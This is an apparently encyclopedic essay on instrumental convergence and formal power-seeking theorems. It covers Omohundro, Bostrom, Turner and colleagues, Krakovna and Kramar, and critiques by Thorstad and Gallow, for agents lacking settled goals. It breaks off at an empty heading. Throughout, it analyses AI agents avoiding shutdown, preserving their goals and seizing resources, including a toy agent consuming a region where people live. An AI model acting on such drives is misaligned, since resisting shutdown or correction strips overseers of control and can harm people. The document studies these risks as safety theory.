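# Instrumental Convergence Arguments for Agents Without Determinate Final Goals

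## What instrumental convergence claims, and how an agent can lack a determinate final goal

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means, such as survival, resources and power. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. For example, a stamp collector might have collecting stamps as a final goal and saving money for the next auction as an instrumental one. Someone who hoped to sail round the world would want money too. The claim matters most in debates about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, because it seems to allow predictions about a machine whose final goals nobody knows. If nearly every goal gives a reason to keep running and to gather resources, a capable machine will have those reasons whatever its makers intended.

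The standard arguments assume an agent with one settled goal. Animals and people do not obviously fit that assumption, because hunger, curiosity and loyalty motivate them at different times and with different strength, and they can get enough of some of the things they want. How much of the prediction still holds for such agents depends on exactly what the thesis claims and on which of the standard assumptions each kind of agent violates.

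### The thesis in Omohundro and Bostrom

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that such systems will try to improve themselves and to write out their goals as a utility function, which scores outcomes. They will also protect that function from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

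In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) argues that a robot whose goal is to play chess will resist being unplugged if it is clever enough to see that it can't play chess while unplugged, even though nobody gave it a wish to live. By the same reasoning, it will copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. Omohundro applied the argument to any architecture and any goal, telling his audience, "I don't care what the goal is."

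In the talk, Omohundro also explains why he expected a single goal. If the robot should play checkers as well as chess, it has to weigh one game against the other, and he proposed a utility function that scores both on one scale. An agent whose choices fit no such function can be exploited. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever improving its position by its own standards. Rivals discover some of these faults and profit from them, and he thought a self-improving machine would look for the rest in its own design and remove them. On this view, capable systems outgrow inconsistent motives. His later *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) starts with a system that already maximises expected utility and therefore develops subgoals concerning resources.

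The wording that later writers usually quote is that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, certain things are convergent means because an agent that has them is more likely to achieve its goal, whichever of a great many goals that is and in most circumstances, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by intelligent agents of many kinds. He listed five:

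- Self-preservation: an agent that is still around later can still act on its goal.
- Goal-content integrity: an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it goes on having them.
- Cognitive enhancement: a better reasoner makes better decisions about almost anything.
- Technological perfection: better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- Resource acquisition: with mature technology, space, matter and energy can serve almost any project.

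Much of the later literature groups survival, resources, information and greater intelligence under the term "power". In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) points out that all of these increase an agent's power to achieve its goals. Power is, loosely, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and each formal treatment defines it more precisely in its own way.

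Bostrom disliked the term "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower may resist. People file tax returns because trouble with the authorities would interfere with most other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file them. For agents without a single goal, the useful sense of the word is the older, psychological one, in which a drive is any standing motive towards some kind of outcome, whether or not it serves a larger goal.

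### Usefulness and pursuit

Bostrom's sentence joins two claims with the word "implying". The first, the usefulness claim, is that having power or resources would help with most final goals. The second, the pursuit claim, is that most capable agents will therefore try to get them. Only the pursuit claim is a prediction about what an agent will do. The philosopher Gallow separates the two claims in *Instrumental Divergence*, using himself as an example. A billion dollars would help him with his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Thorstad (2026) makes the same distinction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calling the claims "Goal Realization" and "Goal Pursuit".

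Bostrom recognized that gaining technology or intelligence is not always worthwhile for an agent. He wrote that better technology takes effort to acquire and learn, and that an agent with a reliable adviser may have little need of its own intelligence. He cites the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He expected the effort involved to matter much less for a superintelligence that has no rivals and can easily reach the resources of space. Such an agent might keep accumulating resources indefinitely, even if each further gain were small.

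An unsettled goal matters when we move from the usefulness claim to the pursuit claim. Thorstad notes that the usefulness claim concerns goals, which we can examine one at a time, while the pursuit claim concerns agents, who have several goals and will not always advance one at the expense of all the others. If answering letters is one of many things a machine partly wants, we can grant that electricity is useful for answering letters and still not know what the machine will do to secure its supply.

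### Utility, reward and delay

Both claims are usually stated in terms of decision theory. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much an agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has a utility of 0, and staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

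If the three numbers are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the right choice changes from taking it to leaving it. An expected-utility maximiser therefore needs definite strengths of preference as well as a ranking, and a creature with a few vague urges may well lack them.

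Representation theorems give the conditions under which such numbers exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility, sets out von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, in which preferences over gambles must satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, the agent finds one at least as good as the other. Transitivity rules out circular preferences like the one through Memphis. Continuity and independence govern how preferences carry over to mixtures of gambles. If all four hold, the agent chooses as though maximising the expected value of some utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units.

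In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by trial and error, a reward function assigns numbers to states, and engineers use it to train an agent or to define what the agent is optimising. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose a program earns a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it runs, with a discount factor of 0.9. An endless run is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. If someone is about to shut the program down after its first step, the run is worth only 1, so the best policy will give up anything short of 9 units to prevent the shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.5, later rewards count for much less, so the endless run is worth 2 and preventing the shutdown is worth only 1. The reward function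 does not mention survival, which is valuable here only because it lets the program earn later rewards.

A trained system's goals may not match the reward function used to train it. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for opening chests with keys. It also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

Defenders and critics of the thesis mostly assume that a single function represents an agent's desires. Tarsney, who defends part of the thesis, assumes that his agent maximises expected utility and calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". Gallow, who rejects most of it, also represents an agent's desires with one function, which assigns a number to each possible world.

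### Five departures from the single goal

Suppose a software assistant handles a small firm's mail, calendar and supplies. In the standard picture, it has one utility function, perhaps the number of tasks it completes over its lifetime, and everything it does is meant to increase that number. The assistant could differ from this picture in at least five ways, each of which removes a different assumption.

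The agent may have many competing drives, such as answering letters promptly, keeping spending down and leaving the staff in peace. A single function can still cover two of these aims if the rate of exchange between them is fixed, so that an hour's delay to a letter always counts for as much as eleven dollars of overspending. Omohundro's function covered chess and checkers in the same way. But if there is no fixed rate, the agent may favor thrift on a morning when an invoice has just arrived and promptness after a complaint, and no single stable weighting explains all its choices. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon took this to be the usual condition of real choosers, who compare jobs by salary, climate and prestige without possessing "a set of weights for comparing the components of a multiple pay-off".

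Its drives may be satiable, meaning that some finite amount satisfies them fully and more adds nothing. The assistant wants ten reams of paper in the cupboard and places no value on an eleventh. Simon's example is a man selling his house who counts any price above $15,000 as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. For an agent with satiable drives, further resources don't always bring further value. Expected utility theory allows this, because a utility function can stay constant above ten reams and still satisfy all four axioms. Simon added that the level at which people are satisfied tends to rise when they find satisfactory options easily, so a drive that is satiable at any given moment may take more to satisfy a year later.

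An agent's drives may be context-bound, affecting its choices only in situations that activate them. Suppose an assistant cares about answering a letter well while the letter is open. When it is ordering paper, it doesn't care about letters and won't spend any money to make sure it can answer them next month. This breaks the assumption that one ranking of outcomes governs every choice. Bostrom's case for self-preservation begins with a final goal "that extends some way into the future", and a drive that is active only in certain situations may give the agent no reason to prepare for the next one. Such an agent can still be instrumentally rational. Bostrom discusses Derek Parfit's imaginary hedonist, who minds pain on a Tuesday while it is Tuesday but is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, and allows that this man could have impeccable instrumental rationality. Shard theory, an account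 of how training forms motives, treats learned motives in general as context-bound. It calls them shards, meaning influences on decisions that past reward has strengthened.

The assistant may have incomplete preferences, which means that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. Suppose it can either finish the annual report early or spare the staff a week of questions, and it prefers neither. A slight improvement to one option shows whether it is indifferent. If it regarded the two as equally good, it would choose the report once the report could be finished an hour earlier still. If its preferences are incomplete, it prefers the earlier report to the original one but still can't rank either against sparing the staff. Such preferences violate the axiom of completeness, and no utility function can represent them, because utilities are real numbers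 and any two real numbers are either equal or ordered. "The classical theory does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples," Simon wrote, and he proposed replacing the single number with a list of several. The encyclopedia's entry on expected utility raises the same doubt about people, since there may be no good answer to whether an ascetic monk's life contains more or less good than a happy libertine's, yet assigning utilities forces a comparison.

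Finally, an agent may have indeterminate preferences, which means that no fact settles which of several rankings is its own. Every evening, the assistant has answered the last letter and left the inbox empty. It could want customers to have answers or want an empty inbox, and these readings predict different choices once it can delete unread mail. If its choice would then depend on some accident, such as how a menu words the option, the choice would not reveal what it had wanted all along, because no earlier fact settled that. A completion is one full ranking that agrees with everything the agent's preferences settle, so the assistant's preferences have at least two completions, one for each reading. Incomplete preferences also have completions, but an agent with incomplete preferences definitely lacks a ranking of the two options, whereas there is no definite answer to how an indeterminate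 agent ranks them.

Indeterminacy in an agent's final goal differs from ignorance of that goal, because it drops the assumption that the agent has a particular utility function to discover. When Gallow and Tarsney treat an agent's utility function as a random draw, the randomness represents observers' uncertainty about a definite goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility that present systems' goals are indeterminate. Several attributions of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour in every situation of interest, and there may be no "ground truth" about which of them a system really has. Researchers can start from an animal's drives to feed, flee, fight and mate, but they dispute what drives a language model has, or whether it has any.

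These departures can occur together. An assistant could have satiable drives that are each active only in certain settings, and no settled way of ranking them when two are active at once. The departures can also threaten different steps of the argument. Satiability bears on how much power an agent would want, and context-bound motives on whether it would plan for power at all.

There are three main positions on what remains of the prediction. The first, which draws on a family of mathematical results known as the power-seeking theorems, is that the structure of an agent's options is enough to support it, because survival and resources keep more outcomes within reach and most possible motives therefore favour choices that secure them. The second, represented by Gallow and Thorstad, is that an agent may not pursue something just because it is useful. Even an agent with a definite goal may not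 seek power if the drawbacks outweigh the benefits or if doing so conflicts with other things it values. The third, associated with shard theory, is that researchers must study the motives a system has actually learned, because what it seeks depends on which drives its training produced and which situations activate them.

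## The case that power-seeking follows from the structure of options

Several researchers have tried to prove that most possible motives favour survival and resources, because these keep more outcomes within reach. The earliest theorem assumes a perfect maximiser of a single utility function. Later theorems assume much less, so they are more relevant to agents without a settled final goal.

### Resources from places the agent does not care about

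Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region. Some actions need resources, and actions can consume or produce them. Resources from one region can be used for actions in another. The agent has a utility function for the state of each region and follows the plan that gives the highest total utility across regions at the end.

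An agent may have a use for a region even if nothing that happens there changes its utility. Solar panels, for example, take energy to build but later return more than they took. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this, which needs some resources but doesn't permanently use them up, a "cheap lunch". They prove that if such a plan fits alongside an optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy gathers resources in the region. This result is weak because the agent might do equally well by staying away. Their second, stronger theorem shows that every optimal strategy gathers the extra resources if they allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them. The third theorem extends this to an agent that does care about the region, as long as it can gain more elsewhere than it could lose there.

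Their toy example is a universe in which each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a cell. It wants ones, and it gives each region a weight. If people live in a region with weight zero, and there are enough zeros elsewhere, the agent burns every cell in that region or all but one, because it can use the energy to turn zeros into ones in regions that have weight. If the people's region has some weight, the agent sets some cells there to 1 and burns others, leaving at most one zero. In both cases, the agent changes the region.

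Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find these theorems trivial. The model is still useful because it shows what the argument assumes, which is that the agent finds the exact best plan, stands outside the world it acts on, and has one utility function that adds up across regions. The second theorem also requires that more resources let the agent achieve something better, which may not hold once its drives are satisfied. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that a result like this depends on a trade-off between values. The mathematics doesn't settle the familiar question of whether a machine's goals would give people so little weight that gains elsewhere outweigh them.

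### Power as average value

To reduce the dependence on any one goal, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, considered all the reward functions an agent might have in a given environment. Their environments consist of a finite number of states, with actions that move the agent from one state to another, possibly with some randomness. They define the power of a state as the average value that an optimal agent could obtain from there, over some pool of reward functions:

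POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, R is a reward function from the pool, and V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R earns starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

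Suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state for ever and collects that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so the off state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there will choose the state with the higher reward. The higher of two rewards averages 2/3, so the agent's starting state has a POWER of 2/3. With three places to settle, POWER approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

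These figures depend on the pool. If the pool's only reward function rewards being off and nothing else, the off state has the highest POWER. A critic could therefore say that the result reflects the choice of pool. Turner and colleagues answer this by comparing each reward function, or each pool of them, with its own rearrangements.

### Three fruits

A robot is at a fork. The left path leads to a cherry, and the right path leads to a table where it can take either an apple or a banana. It values the three fruits at 10, 5 and 0, but we don't know which fruit has which value. The cherry gets the 10 in two of the six possible assignments, so the robot goes left in two cases and right in four.

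The particular numbers don't matter. If an assignment makes the cherry strictly the best fruit, swapping the values of the cherry and the apple makes the apple best, and swapping those of the cherry and the banana makes the banana best. Each assignment that sends the robot left therefore yields two that send it right. Different assignments never yield the same result, because undoing the swap recovers the original. So at least two thirds of the permutations favour the right path or make the two paths equally good.

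To generalise this, Turner and colleagues first describe each option by how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. They then say that one set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. The right path contains two copies of the left, because we can swap the cherry's label with either the apple's or the banana's.

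Having more options isn't enough. Suppose that the right path offered two lotteries instead, one with a 70 per cent chance of the apple and a 30 per cent chance of the banana, and the other with the chances reversed. That makes two options against one, but no relabelling turns a certain cherry into a lottery. If the values are 10, 9 and 0, the cherry wins whenever it is worth 10 or 9, because the better lottery is then worth at most 7. The majority of cases, four out of six, now favour the cherry.

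The other step is to define "most". For any reward function, collect all the functions that assign the same rewards to the states in a different order. A comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every such collection, at least as many members agree with it as disagree. This is weaker than the everyday meaning, since an even split is enough and every permutation counts equally. The definition also compares only two options at a time, so it need not produce a ranking from least to most powerful. Option A can beat option B under two-thirds of the permutations, B can beat C under two-thirds, and C can beat A under two-thirds.

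With these definitions, Turner and colleagues prove that a state whose options contain a copy of another state's options has at least as much POWER for most pools of reward functions. Under further conditions on how the paths divide, the action that keeps the larger set of options open is also optimal for most reward functions. Both results hold at every discount factor, but they require symmetries that few environments have. A more widely applicable theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, for which only the states they end up in matter. Being off is one such state, and a typical environment has many others, so avoiding being switched off is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, going left into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings.

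Still, the optimal move doesn't always lead to the state with more POWER. In one of their examples, going north leads to a state with three possible endings, and going north-east leads to a state with only two of those three. The first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3, but north is the better move only one time in three, because it is the longer route to the two shared endings.

### From optimal choice to retargetable choice

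In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) observed that arguments like the one about the fruit work even if the robot doesn't pick the best fruit, as long as its choice changes when the fruits swap values. A decision rule is retargetable if changing some parameter, such as a utility function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

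Let A be a smaller set of outcomes and B a larger one. A rule is n-retargetable from A to B if every parameter setting that makes it favour A has n permutations that make it favour B. The permuted settings must be ones that the rule could receive, and no two of them may coincide. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, among all the permutations of any given setting, at least n times as many then make the rule favour B as make it favour A. If ties count towards B, its share of the settings is at least n/(n + 1). For an agent that has a hundred copies of the "off" outcome available when it stays on, that is just over 99 per cent.

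They work out all six permutations for four decision rules, using a ghost, a cherry and an apple in a game of Pac-Man. Applied to the robot at the fork, their figures give these chances of going right:

| Cherry, apple, banana | Picks the best | Picks the worst | Usually picks better fruit | Picks any fruit worth at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
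| 5, 10, 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 100% | 0% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | 100% | 0% | over 99.9% | 100% |

The last column describes a satisficer, which chooses at random among all options above some threshold. People have hoped that such agents would be safer because they don't push for the best possible result. In this example, the satisficer never favors going left. It always goes right in two cases and is equally likely to go either way in the other four.

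Turner and Tadepalli show that the larger set wins the vote in the same way for a long list of decision-makers:

- agents that maximise expected utility, including those that break ties at random
- agents that minimise expected utility
- Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its expected utility
- agents that draw a few options at random and take the best of them
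- satisficers
- quantilisers, which pick at random from, say, the top tenth of all options
- any other agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options

This is the strongest form of the argument that power-seeking comes from the structure of the environment. It applies to agents that maximize expected utility, minimize it or settle for enough of it, and a designer can't escape it by inventing a cleverer rule for turning expected utilities into choices.

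The theorem's generality limits what it implies about an agent's motivation. Averaged over the six rows of the table, the chance of going right is two thirds in every column. A robot that ignores the values and grabs a fruit at random also goes right two thirds of the time, and Turner and Tadepalli count this robot as retargetable. Its "tendency to seek power" means only that two of the three fruits are on the right. For such an agent, the theorem predicts where it will probably end up but not how hard it would work to get there. The satisficer in the table would accept a cherry worth 5 as readily as an apple worth 10, so it has no reason to make an extra effort for the apple.

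A rule that does the same thing whatever its parameters isn't retargetable. Some learning systems aren't retargetable because they aren't capable enough. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, a learning method from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so no change of reward could send it elsewhere. Suppose that a better method can explore three more rooms and is rewarded for the items it holds at the end. The first room contains only a key, while the other rooms also contain a sword. It will stay in the first room only if the key is worth more than the sword, and swapping the two rewards will then make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods are generally more retargetable, because people value methods they can use for many different tasks.

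The argument also depends on whether the parameter concerns outcomes or actions. The player in this game starts at the top of a ladder and has five possible moves. Suppose every move except climbing down kills it. If its reward depends on final outcomes, most permutations favour climbing down, because almost all outcomes in the game require staying alive. But if its reward depends on the moves themselves, most permutations favour one of the four fatal moves. An agent that has urges to act in certain ways but no concern for the consequences could be perfectly retargetable and still walk off the platform. The structure of options therefore supports the prediction only for motives that concern outcomes some way ahead.

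For agents without a determinate goal, the most promising feature of the 2022 result is that the training process itself can be retargetable. Training produces a policy from the reward function engineers choose, and a different reward function would have produced a different policy. This can be true even if the trained agent has no single utility function. It is a further question whether it is true of an agent made of context-bound shards.

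### What training leaves open

A natural worry is that an agent's goals are not random, because training shapes them and the designers choose the training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies the retargeting theorem to the goals that remain possible after training. Krakovna and Kramar call these the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

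One example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end produced the same behaviour, and training did not select between them. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a situation unlike any it met in training and give it the option of shutting down. Since the agent never visited these new states, rearranging their rewards doesn't change how well a goal fits the training data. In this model, the agent collects the reward for the shutdown state only once, but it can return repeatedly to some of the other states. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting makes shutdown suboptimal.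 With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with the training data lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so with nine the share is at least 90 per cent.

The number of states that count depends on how patient the agent is. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state where the agent can settle counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent must be able to reach it in one step, because settling anywhere further away is worth no more than a single immediate reward for shutting down.

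### The conditions an agent must meet

The general theorem of Turner and Tadepalli doesn't mention goals, and it applies to an agent, or to the process that produced it, if three things are true:

1. Its choice between the smaller and the larger set of outcomes depends on a parameter whose entries we can permute, or else it favours the larger set whatever the parameter is.
2. For every setting that favours the smaller set, n permutations favour the larger one, and no two of these permuted settings are the same.
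3. The permuted settings are among those that the agent or the process could have had.

For agents that decide by expected utility, the second condition holds whenever the larger set contains n copies of the smaller and the relevant swaps leave the full range of available options unchanged. The older theorem of Turner and colleagues also assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy in a finite, fully observable environment. The shutdown result further assumes that the agent cares about long-run average reward. Krakovna and Kramar need six assumptions: the agent learns a goal, training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, states and actions are finite in number, rewards are never negative, the discount factor is high, and the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state from training.

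Some of the departures from a single goal, such as competing drives that trade off at fixed rates, pass these tests easily. Incomplete and indeterminate preferences are harder, because every decision-maker listed above starts with one number for each outcome, and agents with these preferences don't have a unique set of such numbers. The general theorem might still cover these agents, but someone would have to show directly that their choices are retargetable.

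### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. He doesn't dispute the proofs, but he argues that they don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

Thorstad calls the first objection "premise shifting". The argument that AI threatens humanity depends on the claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower people permanently, but the theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. It defines power as the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales or drink green tea seeks power in this sense when it puts itself in a better position to do so. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from there to taking resources at other agents' expense, and they say that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others. Thorstad adds, following Gallow, that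 getting rid of people might close options as well as open them. Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open when an agent's desires are drawn at random.

The objection shows that the theorem doesn't prove catastrophe. It is weaker against the pursuit claim, which doesn't require one. An agent that resists being switched off is already doing part of what Omohundro predicted. The regions model could also supply the missing step, since it does concern taking resources, but only for agents that care little about what they take.

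The second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going in. Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents really would go in, engineers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would instead see that the dreams are much alike and treat Dreamland as they treat being off, then counting states was never a good guide to their behaviour.

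The first answer is acceptable if we only want to predict behaviour. An agent that cared separately about each of a million dreams might well enter Dreamland, which would confirm that the number of options matters. The second answer is more plausible, and Thorstad himself finds it attractive, but we can accept it and still count options. In the example of the key and the sword, Turner and Tadepalli permute the rewards for kinds of item instead of those for every possible screen. Similarly, if an agent's goals concern whales and tea, and all dreams are alike in those respects, then Dreamland counts as one outcome and the world outside still counts as many. But this reply requires us to know which differences the agent cares about, so the argument again depends on some of the content of its goals.

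Thorstad's third objection is the most serious. An agent acts on the values it has, and facts about permutations of those values are, in his word, "inert". Suppose an agent values being off at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less. It will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of these numbers would have kept it running. The permutations are relevant only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, which he values at 1 and −100. He could not easily have valued them the other way round, and adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him any more likely to harm her.

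Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They note that counting permutations gives each one equal weight, that some may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good reward functions. Many permutations also produce reward functions that nobody would write. An engineer who wants a robot to walk to the right might reward walking left by mistake, but would be very unlikely to reward a thousand positions in scrambled order.

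The best reply, from Krakovna and Kramar, is that permutations of the goals that training failed to tell apart are real possibilities, as the agent that ran past the coin showed. The strength of this reply depends on how much training favours goals that accept shutdown. Suppose there are n shutdown-avoiding goals for each one that accepts shutdown, and training makes each accepting goal w times as likely as each avoiding goal. The chance that the agent avoids shutdown is then n/(n + w). If n is 9 and training favours neither kind of goal (w = 1), this is 90 per cent. If w is 81, it falls to 10 per cent. When n is large, training has to be very selective to make shutdown avoidance unlikely, and Thorstad thinks it will be for capable systems with broad training. He points out that language models already understand a good deal about human morality, and that a system trained on most of human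 knowledge is unlikely to confuse keys with chests. The theorems can't settle this disagreement because they don't describe how training selects among goals.

### Turner's reservations and the range of the prediction

Alexander Turner, who led the work on both theorems, came to have similar doubts. He and Tadepalli had already warned in a footnote to their paper that reward changes a network during training but does not guarantee that the network will aim at reward afterwards. Turner later judged that the first paper mistakenly treats reward as the trained agent's target, and that the second makes the same mistake less badly. He also decided that optimal policies are a misleading model of trained systems, and added disclaimers to the first paper. He still thinks the later theorem is informative about systems that choose according to outcomes, such as how many diamonds or paperclips will result,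 but he has become more enthusiastic about shard theory.

Tarsney accepts that power-seeking is instrumentally convergent in one sense, but argues that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so its tendency to seek power can't be used to predict its choice. The copy relation also leaves some options unranked. If one job offers money and another offers free time, neither set of futures need contain a copy of the other, and then the theorems can't be used to predict which job the agent will choose. Tarsney expects the prediction that agents will seek power to be most useful where an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

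## The case that useful means need not be pursued

The power-seeking theorems are about how many possible goals favour one option over another. Gallow also counts goals, but he mostly finds that a goal is as likely to favour one option as the other. He and Thorstad both deny that we can infer from a means being useful that agents will pursue it. Tarsney tries to defend a limited version of the claim that agents will pursue useful means.

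### Desires drawn at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. Sia's utility function assigns a value to each possible world, meaning each complete way things might turn out. Gallow draws this function at random under three conditions. First, we expect the same value, μ, for every world. Second, a world's value is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount. Third, we learn nothing about one world's value from another's.

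Sia's worlds include its actions as well as their results. The robot that chose between a cherry, an apple and a banana cared only about which fruit it ended up with, but Sia may also care about how it brings a result about. Gallow insists on this because the usual stories leave it out. If Sia wants to calculate the digits of pi, it might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to turn people into computer parts.

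His central result is that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of the values of worlds. Each value is as likely to lie above μ as the same distance below it, so the sum is as likely to be positive as negative. This holds even if one act is building a power station and the other is dancing the Macarena.

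With three or more acts, even odds in every pair do not guarantee that each act is equally likely to be chosen. Gallow proves that each of n acts has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being Sia's choice. An act has a one-in-two chance of beating any single rival, and beating some rivals never makes it less likely to beat the rest. Multiplying the halves gives the minimum, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. For ten acts it is about 0.2 per cent, compared with an equal share of 10 per cent, so Sia could still have a strong tendency to choose or avoid a particular act.

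### Three biases

Gallow does find some tendencies, including a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. His proof of this bias further assumes that the values of all worlds follow the same normal distribution. He measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability it gives to each world, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act that leads to one world for certain scores 1, and a fair coin toss between two worlds scores about 0.71. The coin toss averages two values, which tends to pull its expected utility towards μ, so the certain act is more likely to be the best available and also more likely to be the worst. If Sia has one certain act and two coin tosses to choose from, it will pick the certain act about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent of the time.

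This bias doesn't obviously favour anything on Bostrom's list. Sia can't foresee what it would choose after becoming more intelligent, so cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance. Keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may also leave more to chance.

A second bias favours keeping one's desires. Suppose that Sia will soon choose between prizes *a* and *b*, and that it can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose *a*. Changing them leads to one world, while keeping them lets Sia pick the better of two others. If the values of the three worlds have the same distribution, the world that follows from changing desires has a one in three chance of being the best, so Sia has a two in three chance of keeping its desires. Gallow considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

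*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. This argument concerns what rationality requires, whereas Gallow's result concerns which future Sia prefers by its present desires, so both can be right. Sia may be rationally permitted to change its goals and still usually prefer to keep them. An agent whose motives come and go with its situation might never compare futures by its present desires.

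The third bias favours acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered one prize a day for five days, and the game ends when it takes one. If the prizes are all certain and their values come from the same distribution, the first is the best only one time in five, so Sia waits on the first day four times in five. Gallow finds this kind of bias both for an agent that settles on a whole plan at the start and for one that chooses afresh each day while foreseeing its later choices.

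This resembles the results of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow argues that a bias towards possible later choices isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Whenever it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most plans involve playing at least once, so a Sia that sticks to its plan is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, other things being equal.

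Even where a bias favours power, a power-seeking act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be very unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either.

### Whole plans and first steps

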